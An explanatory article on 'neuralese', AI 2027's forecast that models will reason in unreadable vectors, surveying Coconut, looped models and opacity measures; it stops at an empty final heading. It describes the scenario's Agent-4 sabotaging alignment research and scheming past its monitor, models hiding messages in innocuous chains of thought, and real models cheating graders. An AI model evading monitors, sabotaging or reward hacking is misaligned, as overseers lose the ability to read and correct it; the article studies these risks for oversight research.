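# Neuralese: the forecast that AI models will reason in vectors instead of text

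## What AI 2027 forecast in April 2025

AI 2027, published in April 2025, is a month-by-month scenario of how AI might overtake people at every kind of mental work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote it with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their material as a story. It follows OpenBrain, a fictional company that stands in for whichever AI lab is ahead. In the story's March 2027, thousands of copies of OpenBrain's model Agent-2 are doing AI research, and one of their breakthroughs lets a model think at length without writing its thoughts down. The scenario's name for this is "neuralese recurrence and memory". OpenBrain builds it into its next system, Agent-3, which programs better and faster than any human. The company's researchers can then no longer read their best models' thoughts.

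In AI 2027, neuralese is reasoning or memory that a model holds in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. AI 2027 forecast that neuralese would make models more capable and much harder to oversee. Both forecasts are based on a limitation of ordinary language models.

### From one token to the next

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector of several thousand numbers, called the token's hidden state, and passes that vector through a stack of layers. Each layer does a fixed amount of computation and adds its result to the vector. AI 2027 calls the channel that carries the vector through the layers the residual stream. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one,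 adds it to the text and starts another pass on the longer text.

The layers also share information between tokens through a mechanism called attention. While the model works on the latest token, attention lets it look up the vectors it computed for earlier tokens, so it does not have to recompute everything.

A model can do only a limited amount of reasoning in a single pass. To do more, it can write down an intermediate result, read it back and continue from there. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, compares this to writing out your working on a hard maths problem. The written working is the model's chain of thought. It makes the model better at hard problems and also happens to leave a record that people can read.

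### The token bottleneck

Attention can carry information forward to later tokens and up to higher layers, but not back down to lower ones. Suppose layer 60 of a 100-layer model computes a result while processing one token. On the next token, attention in layer 61 can retrieve that result, which leaves 40 layers to build on it. Layer 100 has no layer above it to retrieve its result, so that result can influence the next pass only through the model's choice of token, which enters at the bottom layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) centres its case for monitoring written reasoning on the claim that, in a standard model, the chain of thought is the only route from later layers to earlier ones.

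If this model had a problem of 1,000 steps, each needing the result of the one before, and each layer did one step, the first pass would reach step 100. The model would then have to write down its intermediate result and read it back to do steps 101 to 200 on the next pass. The whole problem would take about ten passes, with text between them. In real models, a layer may do more or less than one step, and an intermediate result may take a whole sentence to write, with one pass for each token. The limit also applies only to steps that depend on one another. A model can do many independent calculations in parallel in one pass.

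So a model that writes can already reason for as long as it has room to write. What bothered the authors of AI 2027 was how little fits through each token. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys log2(100,000) = 16.6 bits, about as much as a single sixteen-bit number can store. The hidden state that the model discards at that moment is far larger. Take a vector of 8,192 numbers at sixteen bits each:

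8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits, and 131,072 ÷ 16.6 ≈ 7,900

One such vector can hold as many bits as 7,900 tokens of text. AI 2027 assumed vectors of "several-thousand" numbers and estimated that they could carry over 1,000 times more information than a token. To avoid the bottleneck, it proposed skipping the token and feeding the final vector straight back into the early layers, as Meta's prototype Coconut did in 2024. Recurrent depth, which runs the same layers several times on a single token, is a different technique, because a model that uses only that still has to reduce its result to a token before it moves on.

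The 7,900 is a ratio of storage sizes, and storage is an upper limit on useful information. Much of what a vector stores is probably of no use to the model. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) treats changes to rounding, or the removal of quantization (storing numbers more coarsely to save memory), as not materially affecting a model's outputs. If the outputs stay the same when the last few bits of each number change, those bits carried little useful information. If only four of every sixteen bits matter, the ratio drops to about 2,000. The numbers in a vector may also repeat one another, and training has to teach the upper layers to write something that the lower layers can use. But the 16.6 bits per token is also an upper limit, reached only when all 100,000 tokens are equally likely, and in ordinary text the next word is often easy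 to guess. The real ratio could be well under 1,000 or well over it, and it does not measure how much better a model would reason.

The consequence for oversight is easier to calculate. Brown-Cohen et al. call it opaque serial depth, the length of the longest chain of dependent operations a model can run between one readable point and the next.

 

Sheffield and colleagues, most of them at the safety research group Redwood Research, give an approximate formula for the depth of standard models, L × (4 log2 d + log2 S + 17), with both logarithms rounded up. L is the number of layers, d the length of the hidden state and S the length of the text in tokens. The logarithms come from the long sums in each layer, which a machine can do fastest by adding numbers in pairs, then adding the results in pairs, and so on. For 100 layers, vectors of 8,192 numbers and a text of a million tokens, the formula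 gives a depth of 100 × (52 + 20 + 17) = 8,900 operations. Writing a longer chain of thought doesn't change that figure, because the reasoning can be read at every token. Replacing 1,000 of those tokens with vectors raises the depth to 8.9 million. In November 2026 no open model that reasons in text had a depth above 17,000, and depth had grown slowly for years.

Opaque depth measures how much reasoning a model could do without writing it down. A model with a large opaque depth might still write down everything that matters, but its architecture wouldn't require it to.

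### Memory that nobody can read

AI 2027 also forecast that models would store long-term memories as vectors. Chatbots and agents in 2025 kept theirs as text notes, while Agent-3 keeps its memory as a bundle of vectors. Some of its memory banks last for a single task, and others serve every agent that works for a particular person or company, or in a particular type of job. One copy can then leave a thought for another in a form that no person could read.

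A memory bank of vectors may matter more for oversight than feedback during a single task, which ends with the task. A model can fetch a vector from the bank, reason further and store the result for the next copy, and this can repeat indefinitely. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that the size of the model and the length of its text then don't limit the hidden reasoning behind a stored item. Sheffield and colleagues find such memory somewhat less worrying than feedback from token to token because the loop is slower, but they still consider it opaque. They describe it as something future models might do, and the memories they know of in current models are text.

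### The date and the ways out

AI 2027 said that, as far as its authors knew, Meta, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had not put neuralese into their frontier models. They guessed that the gain was too small to justify slower training. They expected the tradeoff to look much better by April 2027, because developers would have found better techniques and post-training (everything after a model has learned to predict text) would make up a larger share of training. They gave no probability for that date. They later added a note that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level general AI and that their median dates were somewhat later, so the scenario's dates were always on the early side of what they believed.

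AI 2027 also allowed that models might not reason in neuralese. Developers might instead train them to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English and just as hard to follow as vectors. Or it might become standard to train English chains of thought to look nice, which could teach models to pass each other messages that look harmless to a monitor. Either would make the models' reasoning hard to monitor, as neuralese does in the story. AI 2027 also considered that the first AIs to automate AI research might still think in mostly faithful English, and said its story would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

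This makes the broad forecast, that people will no longer be able to follow models' actual reasoning, much more likely to be right than the narrow one about vectors, but also harder to check. Opaque serial depth, the measure from Sheffield and colleagues, would detect an artificial language written in newly invented tokens, because they do not accept such a language as readable. The measure deliberately ignores ordinary post-training, so it would miss a language that developed from the existing vocabulary during that training, however garbled it looked to people, as well as English that the training had made misleading. A laboratory could therefore report an unchanged depth while its models' written reasoning became worthless as evidence.

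### Why readable thoughts mattered to the authors

AI 2027 uses "misalignment" to mean that a model has come out of training with goals other than those its developers intended. Researchers can sometimes detect a model's misbehavior by reading its reasoning. Shortly before the forecast, OpenAI researchers had caught models cheating the grading system during a training run, partly because the models had written "let's hack" in their chains of thought.

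In AI 2027's scenario, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, is working against the company by September 2027, and the older Agent-3 has the job of monitoring it. Agent-4's neuralese is as incomprehensible to Agent-3 as Agent-3's is to people, so the evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Probes, which look for patterns in a model's internal activity, keep flagging thoughts of deception and takeover, but they also raise false alarms. Agent-4 does better at some alignment research when researchers add random noise to it, which suggests it had been spending effort on sabotage. The safety team wants to shelve the model, but the managers can reasonably reply that the evidence is inconclusive.

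In AI 2027's more hopeful ending, an oversight committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain locks the shared memory bank, so half a million copies of Agent-4 have to communicate through English Slack messages that weaker models can read. Questioned separately, the copies contradict one another. The company shuts Agent-4 down and builds Safer-1, which thinks in English and whose training does not reward pleasant-looking thoughts. Safer-1 is misaligned too, but people can see it plotting. It also speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. Both figures are guesses about imaginary systems, so they reflect the loss of speed assumed in the scenario and are not evidence of how large a real one would be.

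In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, which gives his own views, Alexander treated the choice between neuralese and English as the difference between the ending in which humanity survives and the one in which it does not. He argued that vectors are faster and richer than English but hide a model's scheming and the content of messages between models. He added that the technology that makes neuralese practical might also produce interpreters for it that are too simple to scheme, which could allow monitoring to resume.

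### An older word for a different problem

The hope of translating neuralese dates back to the paper that coined the word, *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017). The Berkeley paper used it for the messages that small cooperating AI agents learned to send each other. In one of the paper's games, two cars have to cross an intersection without seeing one another. They avoid a crash by exchanging vectors, and an observer cannot tell whether those vectors give exact positions or only announce that a car is entering. In another game, one agent has to tell its partner which of two pictured birds is the target.

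No dictionary existed for translating the agents' vectors into English, so the three researchers defined a vector and an English phrase as having the same meaning if they lead a listener to the same conclusions about what the speaker is seeing. For each vector, they calculated the probability of every possible situation, given that the agent had sent that vector. They did the same for phrases that human players had used in the game, and chose the phrase with the smallest average difference between the two sets of probabilities. They measured the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two sets match. They also proved, for a simplified game with a rational listener and rewards between 0 and 1, that a translation with a difference of at most D lowers the players' expected reward by at most √(2D), so a difference of 0.02 would lower it by at most 0.2.

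"Translating Neuralese" explains why it does not match messages by the actions they produce. Suppose a language's only words for the number of sides of a shape are "few" and "many", and a listener must pull a lever marked large or small. If a hexagon happens to be large, and "few" gets the listener to pull the right lever, a translator judged on results will translate "hexagon" as "few". The listener then pulls the right lever but wrongly believes that the shape has few sides. OpenBrain's researchers run the same risk when they ask Agent-3 to summarise its thoughts.

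Matching beliefs avoids that problem, but it needs human players of the same game and a way to sample the situations a speaker might be in. That is manageable for two cars at a crossing, but it is hard to see where either would come from for a model doing months of research. The method also recovers only what the speaker saw. If a model had one vector for "I will do this task" and another for "I will sabotage this task", and used both in the same circumstances, the dictionary would give them the same translation.

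## The prototypes that existed when the forecast was made

Small models could already do some of what AI 2027 described. The prototype it cited, Meta's Coconut, had appeared in December 2024. *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, by Geiping, McLeish and colleagues, presented a different design in February 2025. Coconut feeds its vectors back to itself (latent feedback), while Geiping's model loops its layers (recurrent depth). The two designs have very different effects on written reasoning, though public debate often treats them as one technique.

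### How Coconut works

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, built Coconut ("chain of continuous thought") on GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019. After the question, a special marker switches the model into latent mode, where the last layer's hidden state, a vector, becomes the next input and the model doesn't choose a word. After a fixed number of these vectors, a second marker switches the model back to writing text.

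GPT-2 had never had to read its own final vectors, so the Meta team trained it in stages. For a problem with three written steps, the training examples looked like this:

- Stage 0: question, step 1, step 2, step 3, answer
- Stage 1: question, vector, step 2, step 3, answer
- Stage 2: question, vector, vector, step 3, answer
- Stage 3: question, vector, vector, vector, answer

For school maths, the team replaced each reasoning step with two vectors. The training objective covered only the text that remained after the vectors, so a vector had to make that text easier to predict but didn't have to summarise the step it replaced. Hao and colleagues hoped this would let the model find a better way to represent the steps than human language.

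Coconut needed the earlier training stages, where it learned from written reasoning. A model that skipped to the last stage scored 14.4% on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, which was no better than a model that answered without any reasoning.

### Coconut's scores

Hao and colleagues also tested Coconut on two sets of logic puzzles made of statements such as "every X is a Y". In ProntoQA the route to the answer is fairly direct. In ProsQA, which they created, the statements form a branching graph with many dead ends. The table gives accuracy, with the average number of generated tokens in brackets. Coconut's counts include its six vectors.

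| Method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written chain of thought | 42.9% (25.0) | 98.8% (92.5) | 77.5% (49.4) |
| Coconut | 34.1% (8.2) | 99.8% (9.0) | 97.0% (14.2) |
| Coconut's training, with blank tokens in place of vectors | 24.1% (2.2) | 100.0% (3.0) | 96.6% (8.2) |
| Answer only | 16.5% (2.2) | 93.8% (3.0) | 76.7% (8.2) |

Coconut used far fewer tokens than written reasoning on all three tests. Its accuracy was almost 20 points higher on ProsQA, about the same on ProntoQA and almost 9 points lower on GSM8K.

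The model in the blank-token row went through the same staged training as Coconut, but with copies of one learned "pause" token in place of the vectors. These tokens give the model extra positions to compute in, but they carry nothing from the last layer back to the first. The model still came within half a point of Coconut on ProsQA. An earlier method that removes the written steps and puts nothing in their place did slightly better than both, at 98.2%. So most of the gain on ProsQA came from the training schedule. The vectors clearly beat the blanks only on GSM8K, by ten points.

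### Several paths in one vector

Hao and colleagues had a more exciting explanation for the ProsQA results. In a small puzzle of the same kind, Rex is an A, every A is both a B and a C, every B is a D, and every C is an E. The question is whether Rex is an E or an F.

In a written chain of thought, the model has to name either B or C next. If it names B, the following step leads to D, which is a dead end, and the model must either go back or invent a link. A vector can represent both options at once. The first vector could put half its weight on B and half on C, and the second could spread the weight over D and E. E is in the question, so the model answers E. This is breadth-first search, which looks at everything one step away, then everything two steps away, and so on.

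The team tested whether Coconut did this by making it return to text after one or two vectors and measuring the probability of each concept it might name. In one puzzle with four possible first steps, the most probable concept after one vector was "lempus", at 0.33. After two vectors, the model gave a probability of 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. A model that wrote down the most probable concept at each step would have followed lempus and missed rorpus.

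That fits a search, but the 0.33 is hard to interpret because a model would spread its probability over four paths whether it was searching them in parallel or couldn't distinguish the right one.

### What happened when researchers interfered with the vectors

Coconut's scores held up when other groups retrained it on GPT-2, but the explanation that it works by search held up much less well. *The Illusion of Superposition?* (Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach, 2026) reports that Coconut scored 99.0% on ProsQA, against 85.3% for written reasoning. *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) reports 98.0% against 79.0% on the same test. It also found that Coconut again did worse than written reasoning on GSM8K, with 35.7% against 41.9%.

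When Rizvi-Martel and colleagues deleted the vectors at test time, GPT-2 still scored 99.0%, and three newer models of up to 1.7 billion parameters lost at most one point. They also checked which concept each vector represented most strongly. When a model wrote out its reasoning, the correct next step was strongest until the end, when the answer became strongest. In Coconut, the final answer was strongest from the start. They concluded that the model had learned a shortcut, solving the puzzle in one pass over the question and then copying the answer from vector to vector.

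Aswal and colleagues repeated Meta's probing on a blank-token model, which had no feedback to carry a search forward. The model showed the same growing preference for the right path, so the pattern can't be evidence that feedback was producing a search.

Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Latent Tokens Think?*, had instead swapped the vectors of one question with those of another. They used four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects. The swap changed Coconut's accuracy by at most 3.4 points, whereas swapping written reasoning lowered it by 19 to 50 points. Swapping is a weaker test than the deletions, because a model can answer many exam questions from memory and the team had trained these models to use vectors on ProntoQA rather than MMLU.

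Different training can make a model depend on its vectors. *How Do Latent Reasoning Methods Perform Under Weak and Strong Supervision?* (2026) reports that ordinary Coconut still scored 97.8% on ProsQA with noise added to its vectors. The researchers then reused examples from earlier training stages in later ones, and in the early stages they trained the model to predict only the next step after the vectors. With both changes, the model scored 93.6% normally and 4.4% with noise. Neither change had that effect alone. Guessing between the two options in each question would score about 50%, so the noise must have broken the model's output rather than just made it guess. This shows that the model needed its vectors, but not that it was using them to search.

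The best evidence for several paths in one vector comes from very small models that Rizvi-Martel and colleagues trained from scratch on a simplified ProsQA. Without vectors, the accuracy of a two-layer model fell from 94.5% to 13.8%. Its vectors put the most weight on the correct next step but still put substantial weight on the wrong neighbours, as a search would. The researchers attribute the failure in GPT-2 to ordinary pretraining, because it teaches a model to settle on one token in its last layers. They may be right, but they also trained the small models to name the next node after each vector, which resembles one of the changes in the noise experiment, so their comparison can't separate the two causes.

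In November 2026, *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning* reported results partly in Coconut's favour. On ProsQA, concepts deeper in the graph tended to gain support at later vectors, with a rank correlation of 0.83, though Aswal and colleagues found a similar pattern in a model without feedback. After the right answer had taken the lead, further vectors also kept changing the leading candidate, and corrections (16.1%) barely outnumbered reversals (15.6%).

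The vectors help more on arithmetic. When Aswal and colleagues removed them, GSM8K accuracy fell from 35.7% to 7.7%. The drop exaggerates their value, because a model trained with six vectors is poorly prepared to work without them. Meta's answer-only model, which was trained without them, scored 16.5%. It is fairer to compare Coconut with the blank-token model. The gap between those two on GSM8K was 10 points in Meta's experiment and 9 in Aswal's, while on ProsQA it was 0.4 and 2.6 points respectively.

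This makes Coconut weaker evidence that neuralese works better than English. Its large gain came on a test where feedback hardly mattered, and writing the steps out worked better when feedback did matter. Most of these models were tiny, though, so we can infer little from the results about how a frontier model would do after years of engineering.

### Running the same layers again

Recurrent depth is the older idea. *Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) replaced the usual stack of different layers with one block that runs repeatedly. The block processes all tokens in parallel, and each repetition adds depth without adding parameters. The model also learns how many times to run the block, up to a maximum. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes that later versions often dropped this stopping rule.

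Geiping and colleagues took looping to 3.5 billion parameters and 800 billion training tokens. Their model has two opening layers (P), a core of four layers that it loops (R), and two closing layers (C). For an input text x and r loops, it computes:

e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1 to r

p = C(sᵣ)

The opening layers turn the text into vectors, e. The core then updates a working state, s, which starts as noise, in a loop. The closing layers turn the final state into probabilities for the next token. Each loop receives both e and the latest state, which have 5,280 numbers each per token. The model joins them into a vector of 10,560 numbers and compresses that back to 5,280 before the four layers of the core run. Supplying e in every loop keeps the process stable and helps it reach the same result whatever the starting noise.

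The model has eight distinct layers and repeats the middle four in a loop. With r loops, it applies 2 + 4r + 2 layers in sequence, which comes to 132 for 32 loops.

The number of loops varied randomly during training. It averaged about 32 and was usually lower, but occasionally much higher, so the model had to give usable answers at many depths. To save memory, the researchers sent the training signal back through only the last eight loops. The February 2025 version of *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* describes three attempts to train the model. In the first, the hidden states of all the tokens became identical. In the second, the model learned to ignore the state from the previous loop, so 32 loops were no better than one. The third run succeeded because the researchers changed the normalization layers and used a much lower learning rate.

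The finished model can also stop looping early, though it wasn't trained to. After each loop it compares its next-token probabilities with those from the loop before, and if the Kullback–Leibler divergence between them is below 0.0005, it stops and writes the token. On exam questions, moral scenarios took 3.5 more loops on average than high-school mathematics. Stopping early lowered the model's score on a test of conversation only slightly, from 5.63 to 5.56.

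### What more loops bought

The table shows the scores Geiping and colleagues reported on SciQ (science questions), HellaSwag (choosing a sensible continuation of a passage) and the harder part of ARC (school science questions that need more reasoning).

| Loops | Layers applied | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 47.1% | 29.3% | 24.1% |
| 4 | 20 | 80.0% | 43.5% | 28.0% |
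| 8 | 36 | 92.1% | 58.5% | 35.2% |
| 16 | 68 | 93.9% | 64.7% | 37.7% |
| 32 | 132 | 93.5% | 65.2% | 38.2% |

In the February 2025 version, HellaSwag scores were near their peak after eight loops. In these later figures, they rise another six points by 16 loops and then barely improve. Scores eventually stopped improving on every task the researchers tried, but GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of programming tasks, kept improving for longer. GSM8K went from 0% with one loop to 42.1% with 32.

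They also trained a twin without loops. After 180 billion tokens it scored 2.2% on GSM8K, against 10.2% for the looped model at the same point. The twin had as many parameters but applied only eight layers per token, so the gap shows that extra computation helps but doesn't show that looping is the best way to use it. OLMo 2, an ordinary model, is a better comparison because a 32-billion-parameter version had also trained on 800 billion tokens and used roughly as much computation. The looped model scored higher on HumanEval (23.2% against 17.7%) and slightly higher on GSM8K (34.6% against 32.4%), even without the chat template used for its 42.1% score. It scored much lower on MMLU, which needs a lot of stored knowledge (31.4% against 59.5%). The two models trained on different texts, but it makes sense that repeating a few layers would help with reasoning more than with remembering facts.

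It is less clear what the loops do. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) raised the possibility that they only refine one answer instead of working through steps. *MODR* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found the design inadequate for tasks that require exploration and adaptivity.

### Where the two designs part

*Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) sorts such methods by where they add computation. Coconut adds positions to the sequence, each holding a vector instead of a token. Looping adds layers without changing the sequence.

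In the prototypes, looping hid more computation between readable tokens than Coconut's vectors did. With six vectors, Coconut makes seven passes through GPT-2's 12 layers before it writes anything, which is 84 layers in a row. Geiping's looped model applies 132 layers per token. But Coconut's total grows with every vector, and 1,000 vectors would mean about 12,000 layers without a readable word. Geiping's model would still apply only 132 layers between one token and the next, even if it reasoned for 1,000 tokens.

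Two of Geiping and colleagues' experiments weaken this distinction. In one, they started each token from the final state of the previous token instead of from noise, which saved one or two loops. That is latent feedback, although the model still wrote every token. In the other, they saved memory by letting later loops overwrite the vectors that earlier loops had stored for attention. With four storage slots and 32 loops, loop 29 stores its vectors in the slot that loop 1 used, and the first loop on the next token reads them from there. A LessWrong post, *recurrent kv cache sharing may undermine the bounded depth*, points out that this lets information from late loops reach early loops on later tokens without passing through the text. How much reasoning a looped model can do outside the text therefore depends on how it stores its vectors as well as how often it loops.

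Coconut replaces the written reasoning steps with vectors, but a looped model without such shortcuts still has to write them out for long problems. Geiping's model scored 42.1% on GSM8K in a chain-of-thought test, where it looped 32 times for each token and wrote out its working.

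## Whether efficiency would force adoption, 2025 to 2026

Coconut's weak results could not settle whether the leading laboratories would adopt neuralese, because much of the case for neuralese is about money. A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before it answers, and each token requires a pass through all the layers. If a vector can carry more information than a word, the model should need fewer passes to reach the same answer, which would make it faster and cheaper to run. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (2026) adds that feedback could make it easier to track something that changes with every token, such as which cup hides the ball in a long shuffle, and to follow several paths at once, as Meta's team believed Coconut did.

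Competition could also push laboratories to adopt neuralese. A laboratory that gave up a large saving to keep its models' reasoning readable would have to trust its rivals to do the same. In AI 2027, OpenBrain is only months ahead of its competitors when it adopts neuralese.

### The cost of training one token at a time

The authors of AI 2027 thought that laboratories had held back because feedback makes training inefficient. When a model learns from existing text, the developer already has every token, so an ordinary model can practise predicting all of them at once. With feedback, part of each token's input is the final vector from the token before, and that vector doesn't exist until the model has finished with the earlier token. For a text of 1,000 tokens, this means:

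- An ordinary model needs one pass, which handles all 1,000 tokens in parallel.
- A model with feedback at every token needs up to 1,000 passes in sequence, each handling one token.
- A model that loops its layers twice needs two runs through them. The second has to wait for the first, but each run handles all 1,000 tokens in parallel.

The feedback model does about as much arithmetic as the ordinary one, but it is slow because AI chips are efficient only when they do many calculations at once, and a single token requires too few. Training would take less than 1,000 times as long, since a pass over one token is quicker than a pass over 1,000 and the developer can process many texts in parallel. But pretraining covers trillions of tokens, so even a threefold slowdown would probably cancel the benefit. The looped model has a milder problem because it uses the chips efficiently, though it does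 about twice the arithmetic.

The penalty applies only in pretraining and the part of post-training where a model imitates example answers, because there the text already exists. In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own attempts at a task and learns from how well they score. It has to write those attempts one token at a time anyway, so passing a vector along slows training very little. This is why *AI 2027* expected feedback to become more attractive as post-training grew.

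### Reinforcement learning needs probabilities

That explanation left out a difficulty with reinforcement learning. Suppose a model gave the word "factor" a probability of 0.20 and began a successful algebra solution with it. Training raises that probability, perhaps to 0.25, and standard methods use the ratio of the new value to the old one (here 1.25) to limit the size of each update. The model computes a vector instead of picking it from a list of alternatives, so the vector has no probability to raise and no ratio to calculate. *SLPO* (2026) describes the search for a workable substitute as an open question.

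*Latent-GRPO* (2026) proposes a method and describes a second problem. If some successful solutions start by factoring and others by completing the square, an ordinary model can learn to make both first steps more likely, but training a single vector towards both can produce an average that leads to neither first step.

### Three passes instead of a thousand

By 2026 researchers had found a way to avoid most of the parallel-training penalty. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) first run the whole text through the model in parallel without feedback. They then shift every final vector one place to the right, combine it with the next token and run the whole text again. The vectors fed into this second pass are slightly out of date because the first pass had no feedback. A third pass uses the vectors from the second, and after that the vectors hardly change. The 1,000-token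 text therefore takes two or three passes.

The researchers, most of them at Microsoft, also did not introduce feedback until late in training. In the run below, 75% of training used one pass, 22% used two and 3% used three, for an average of 1.28. Without the three-pass training, the model became unstable when feedback continued for longer than it had in training.

The model has a billion parameters and still writes a token at every step, passing the vector along with it. The table gives scores after instruction tuning, in which a model learns from example requests and answers. MATH-500 tests maths, like GSM8K, and MBPP tests programming, like HumanEval. The column headings show how many tokens each model had seen in pretraining.

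| Test | Ordinary, 200 billion | Feedback model with feedback off, 200 billion | Feedback model with feedback on, 200 billion | Ordinary, 400 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 62.9% | 64.5% | 67.9% | 68.4% |
| MATH-500 | 42.4% | 43.8% | 45.6% | 46.4% |
| HumanEval | 37.2% | 42.5% | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| MBPP | 38.6% | 38.4% | 39.8% | 40.3% |

With feedback on, the model scored within a point of an ordinary model trained on twice as much text. Its pretraining used as much computation as training an ordinary model on 256 billion tokens, though instruction tuning then used three passes throughout. Some of the benefit came from the training method rather than from feedback while answering, since about two-thirds of the gain on HumanEval remained with feedback off.

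If vectors can replace written steps, feedback should also shorten a model's reasoning. It often did before instruction tuning, but the effect was weaker after tuning or when the prompt contained worked examples. Wang and colleagues suspect that the examples, drawn from ordinary token-by-token reasoning, led the model to write out every step again. Training the model on its own attempts might prevent this, but they haven't tried it.

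A developer could also spend the extra computation on something else. *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier* (Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues, 2026) compared ordinary and feedback models of 60 million to 778 million parameters. Feedback raised the training computation per token by 20% to 27%. The feedback model got as much computation as an ordinary model of the same size would need to read its training data twice. To predict text equally well, feedback needed 8% more computation with 12.5 different tokens of text per parameter, but 44% to 48% less with 400. Models of 1 to 10 billion parameters typically train on about 1,000 tokens per parameter, counting repeats, which is much closer to the case with 400.

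The result reverses if the developer can choose the size of the model. According to the formula that Huang and colleagues fitted to their results, an ordinary model made 20% to 27% larger, so that it takes as much compute to train as the feedback model, predicts text slightly better in every case. But the larger model also uses more compute for every token it writes after training. Feedback therefore looks like a good way to reduce the compute needed to run a model, which may matter more to a company with many users than getting the best model for a given training budget.

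### What looping saves

Looping keeps training parallel. In July 2026, the Chinese recruitment company Boss Zhipin released Nanbeige4.2-3B, a downloadable model that sends each token through its 22 layers twice. Sebastian Raschka, who writes about model architectures, compared it with an ordinary 44-layer model. The looped model stores half as many layer weights but does as much computation. It also needs as much attention memory, because each layer produces different vectors on its second run. Halloran (2026) found in *Nanbeige4.2-3B on Apple Silicon* that the extra memory still hindered agent tasks on Apple computers after he had fixed the software bugs. Reading the prompt in chunks let the model handle texts 2.7 times as long.

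*Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) reports that sharing attention memory between the two runs halved the memory but made the model worse, so the developers kept each run's memory separate. This was probably also safer for oversight, because shared memory can let hidden information pass from one token to the next, as it could in Geiping's model. The final model scored 92.7% on GSM8K before post-training, compared with 85.9% for its predecessor. It had also trained on more and better data, so the improvement doesn't show how much looping helped.

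Ouro, an earlier pair of looped models from ByteDance, raises a similar problem. *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (2025) reports that the two models, with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters, match ordinary models of up to 12 billion parameters on a wide range of tests. But the larger one runs its 48 layers four times, so it uses roughly as much computation as a ten-billion-parameter model, which makes the match less surprising.

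*SMELT* (2026), from Tsinghua University, ByteDance and others, makes a fairer comparison. Its models contain many small sub-networks called experts but use only eight per layer for each token, so the researchers could add parameters without adding much computation. In one pair, the ordinary model has 12 layers, vectors of 1,280 numbers and 192 experts per layer. The looped model runs its middle six layers twice, for 18 layer runs in total. It uses narrower vectors of 1,056 numbers to offset the extra computation, and 288 experts per layer to make up for the lost parameters. Its computation per token, total parameters and attention memory are all within about 4% of the ordinary model's.

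The researchers repeated this at four sizes, up to 54 billion parameters, and estimated that looping reaches the same prediction error with 6.8% to 18.0% less training computation. The saving grew with the training budget. The estimates are very uncertain, with 95% intervals of 8% to 28% for the highest estimate and 1% to 22% for an estimate of 10%.

*SMELT* found that running the looped layers twice worked better than running them three or four times, because each further run left less computation for the width of the model. Nanbeige's developers also settled on two runs, as did *LoopCoder-v2* (2026), which found that looping and written reasoning helped more together than the sum of their separate gains. So the evidence on efficiency favours a small amount of looping in a model that still writes out its reasoning. In the SMELT example, looping only raises the number of layers between one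 readable token and the next from 12 to 18, whereas with Coconut's method the number grows with every vector.

### An agent that switches between vectors and text

In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) adapted Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to replace part of their written reasoning with vectors, as Coconut did, but in larger models that can also use tools. The model decides when to switch from text to vectors. A small adapter then turns the final vector from each step into the next input. The model returns to text when the adapter's output is closer to the exit marker than to any other token. It needs text to run code or search the web.

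Zou and colleagues work around the missing probabilities by counting only the text's probabilities. Each vector is fully determined by what came before it, so the probability of a whole attempt is the product of the probabilities of its written tokens. They record the vectors from each attempt and feed them back unchanged while they update the model. Wang and colleagues had considered the same method and saw two drawbacks. The updated model might have computed different vectors, and the training signal no longer flows back through the vectors to the steps that produced them. The model learns what to write after a given vector more directly than it learns to produce a better vector.

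Compared with text-only agents, the hybrid agents used 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens, ran 1.8 to 2.6 times faster and cut computing costs by a factor of 2.7 to 3.7. Zou and colleagues put the average improvement in performance at 10.4%, but it varied a lot between tasks. At 14 billion parameters, the hybrid agent scored 88.2% on MATH-500, against 87.4% for the best text-only agent. On WebWalker, which tests finding information on websites, it scored 49.5% against 40.5%. The researchers gave no reward for using vectors, yet the model moved more of its reasoning into them as reinforcement learning went on, as people who expect efficiency to force adoption would predict.

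One of the paper's experiments counts against the bandwidth argument, though. The researchers had trained the adapter to produce vectors close to those of the words they replaced. When they swapped each vector for that of the nearest token, the 14-billion-parameter model's score on MATH-500 fell by only one point, to 87.2%. Swapping in vectors from a different problem lowered it to 48.6%, so the model did depend on the vectors' content. But nearly everything useful in each vector fitted into one token, which suggests that the savings came mostly from terser reasoning rather than from vectors carrying more information than tokens. A model trained to reason equally tersely in text might do about as well.

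It also means people can follow much of this agent's latent reasoning by printing the words nearest to its vectors. If a developer let the vectors move away from words to fit more information into them, people probably couldn't follow the reasoning this way.

### Memory in vectors

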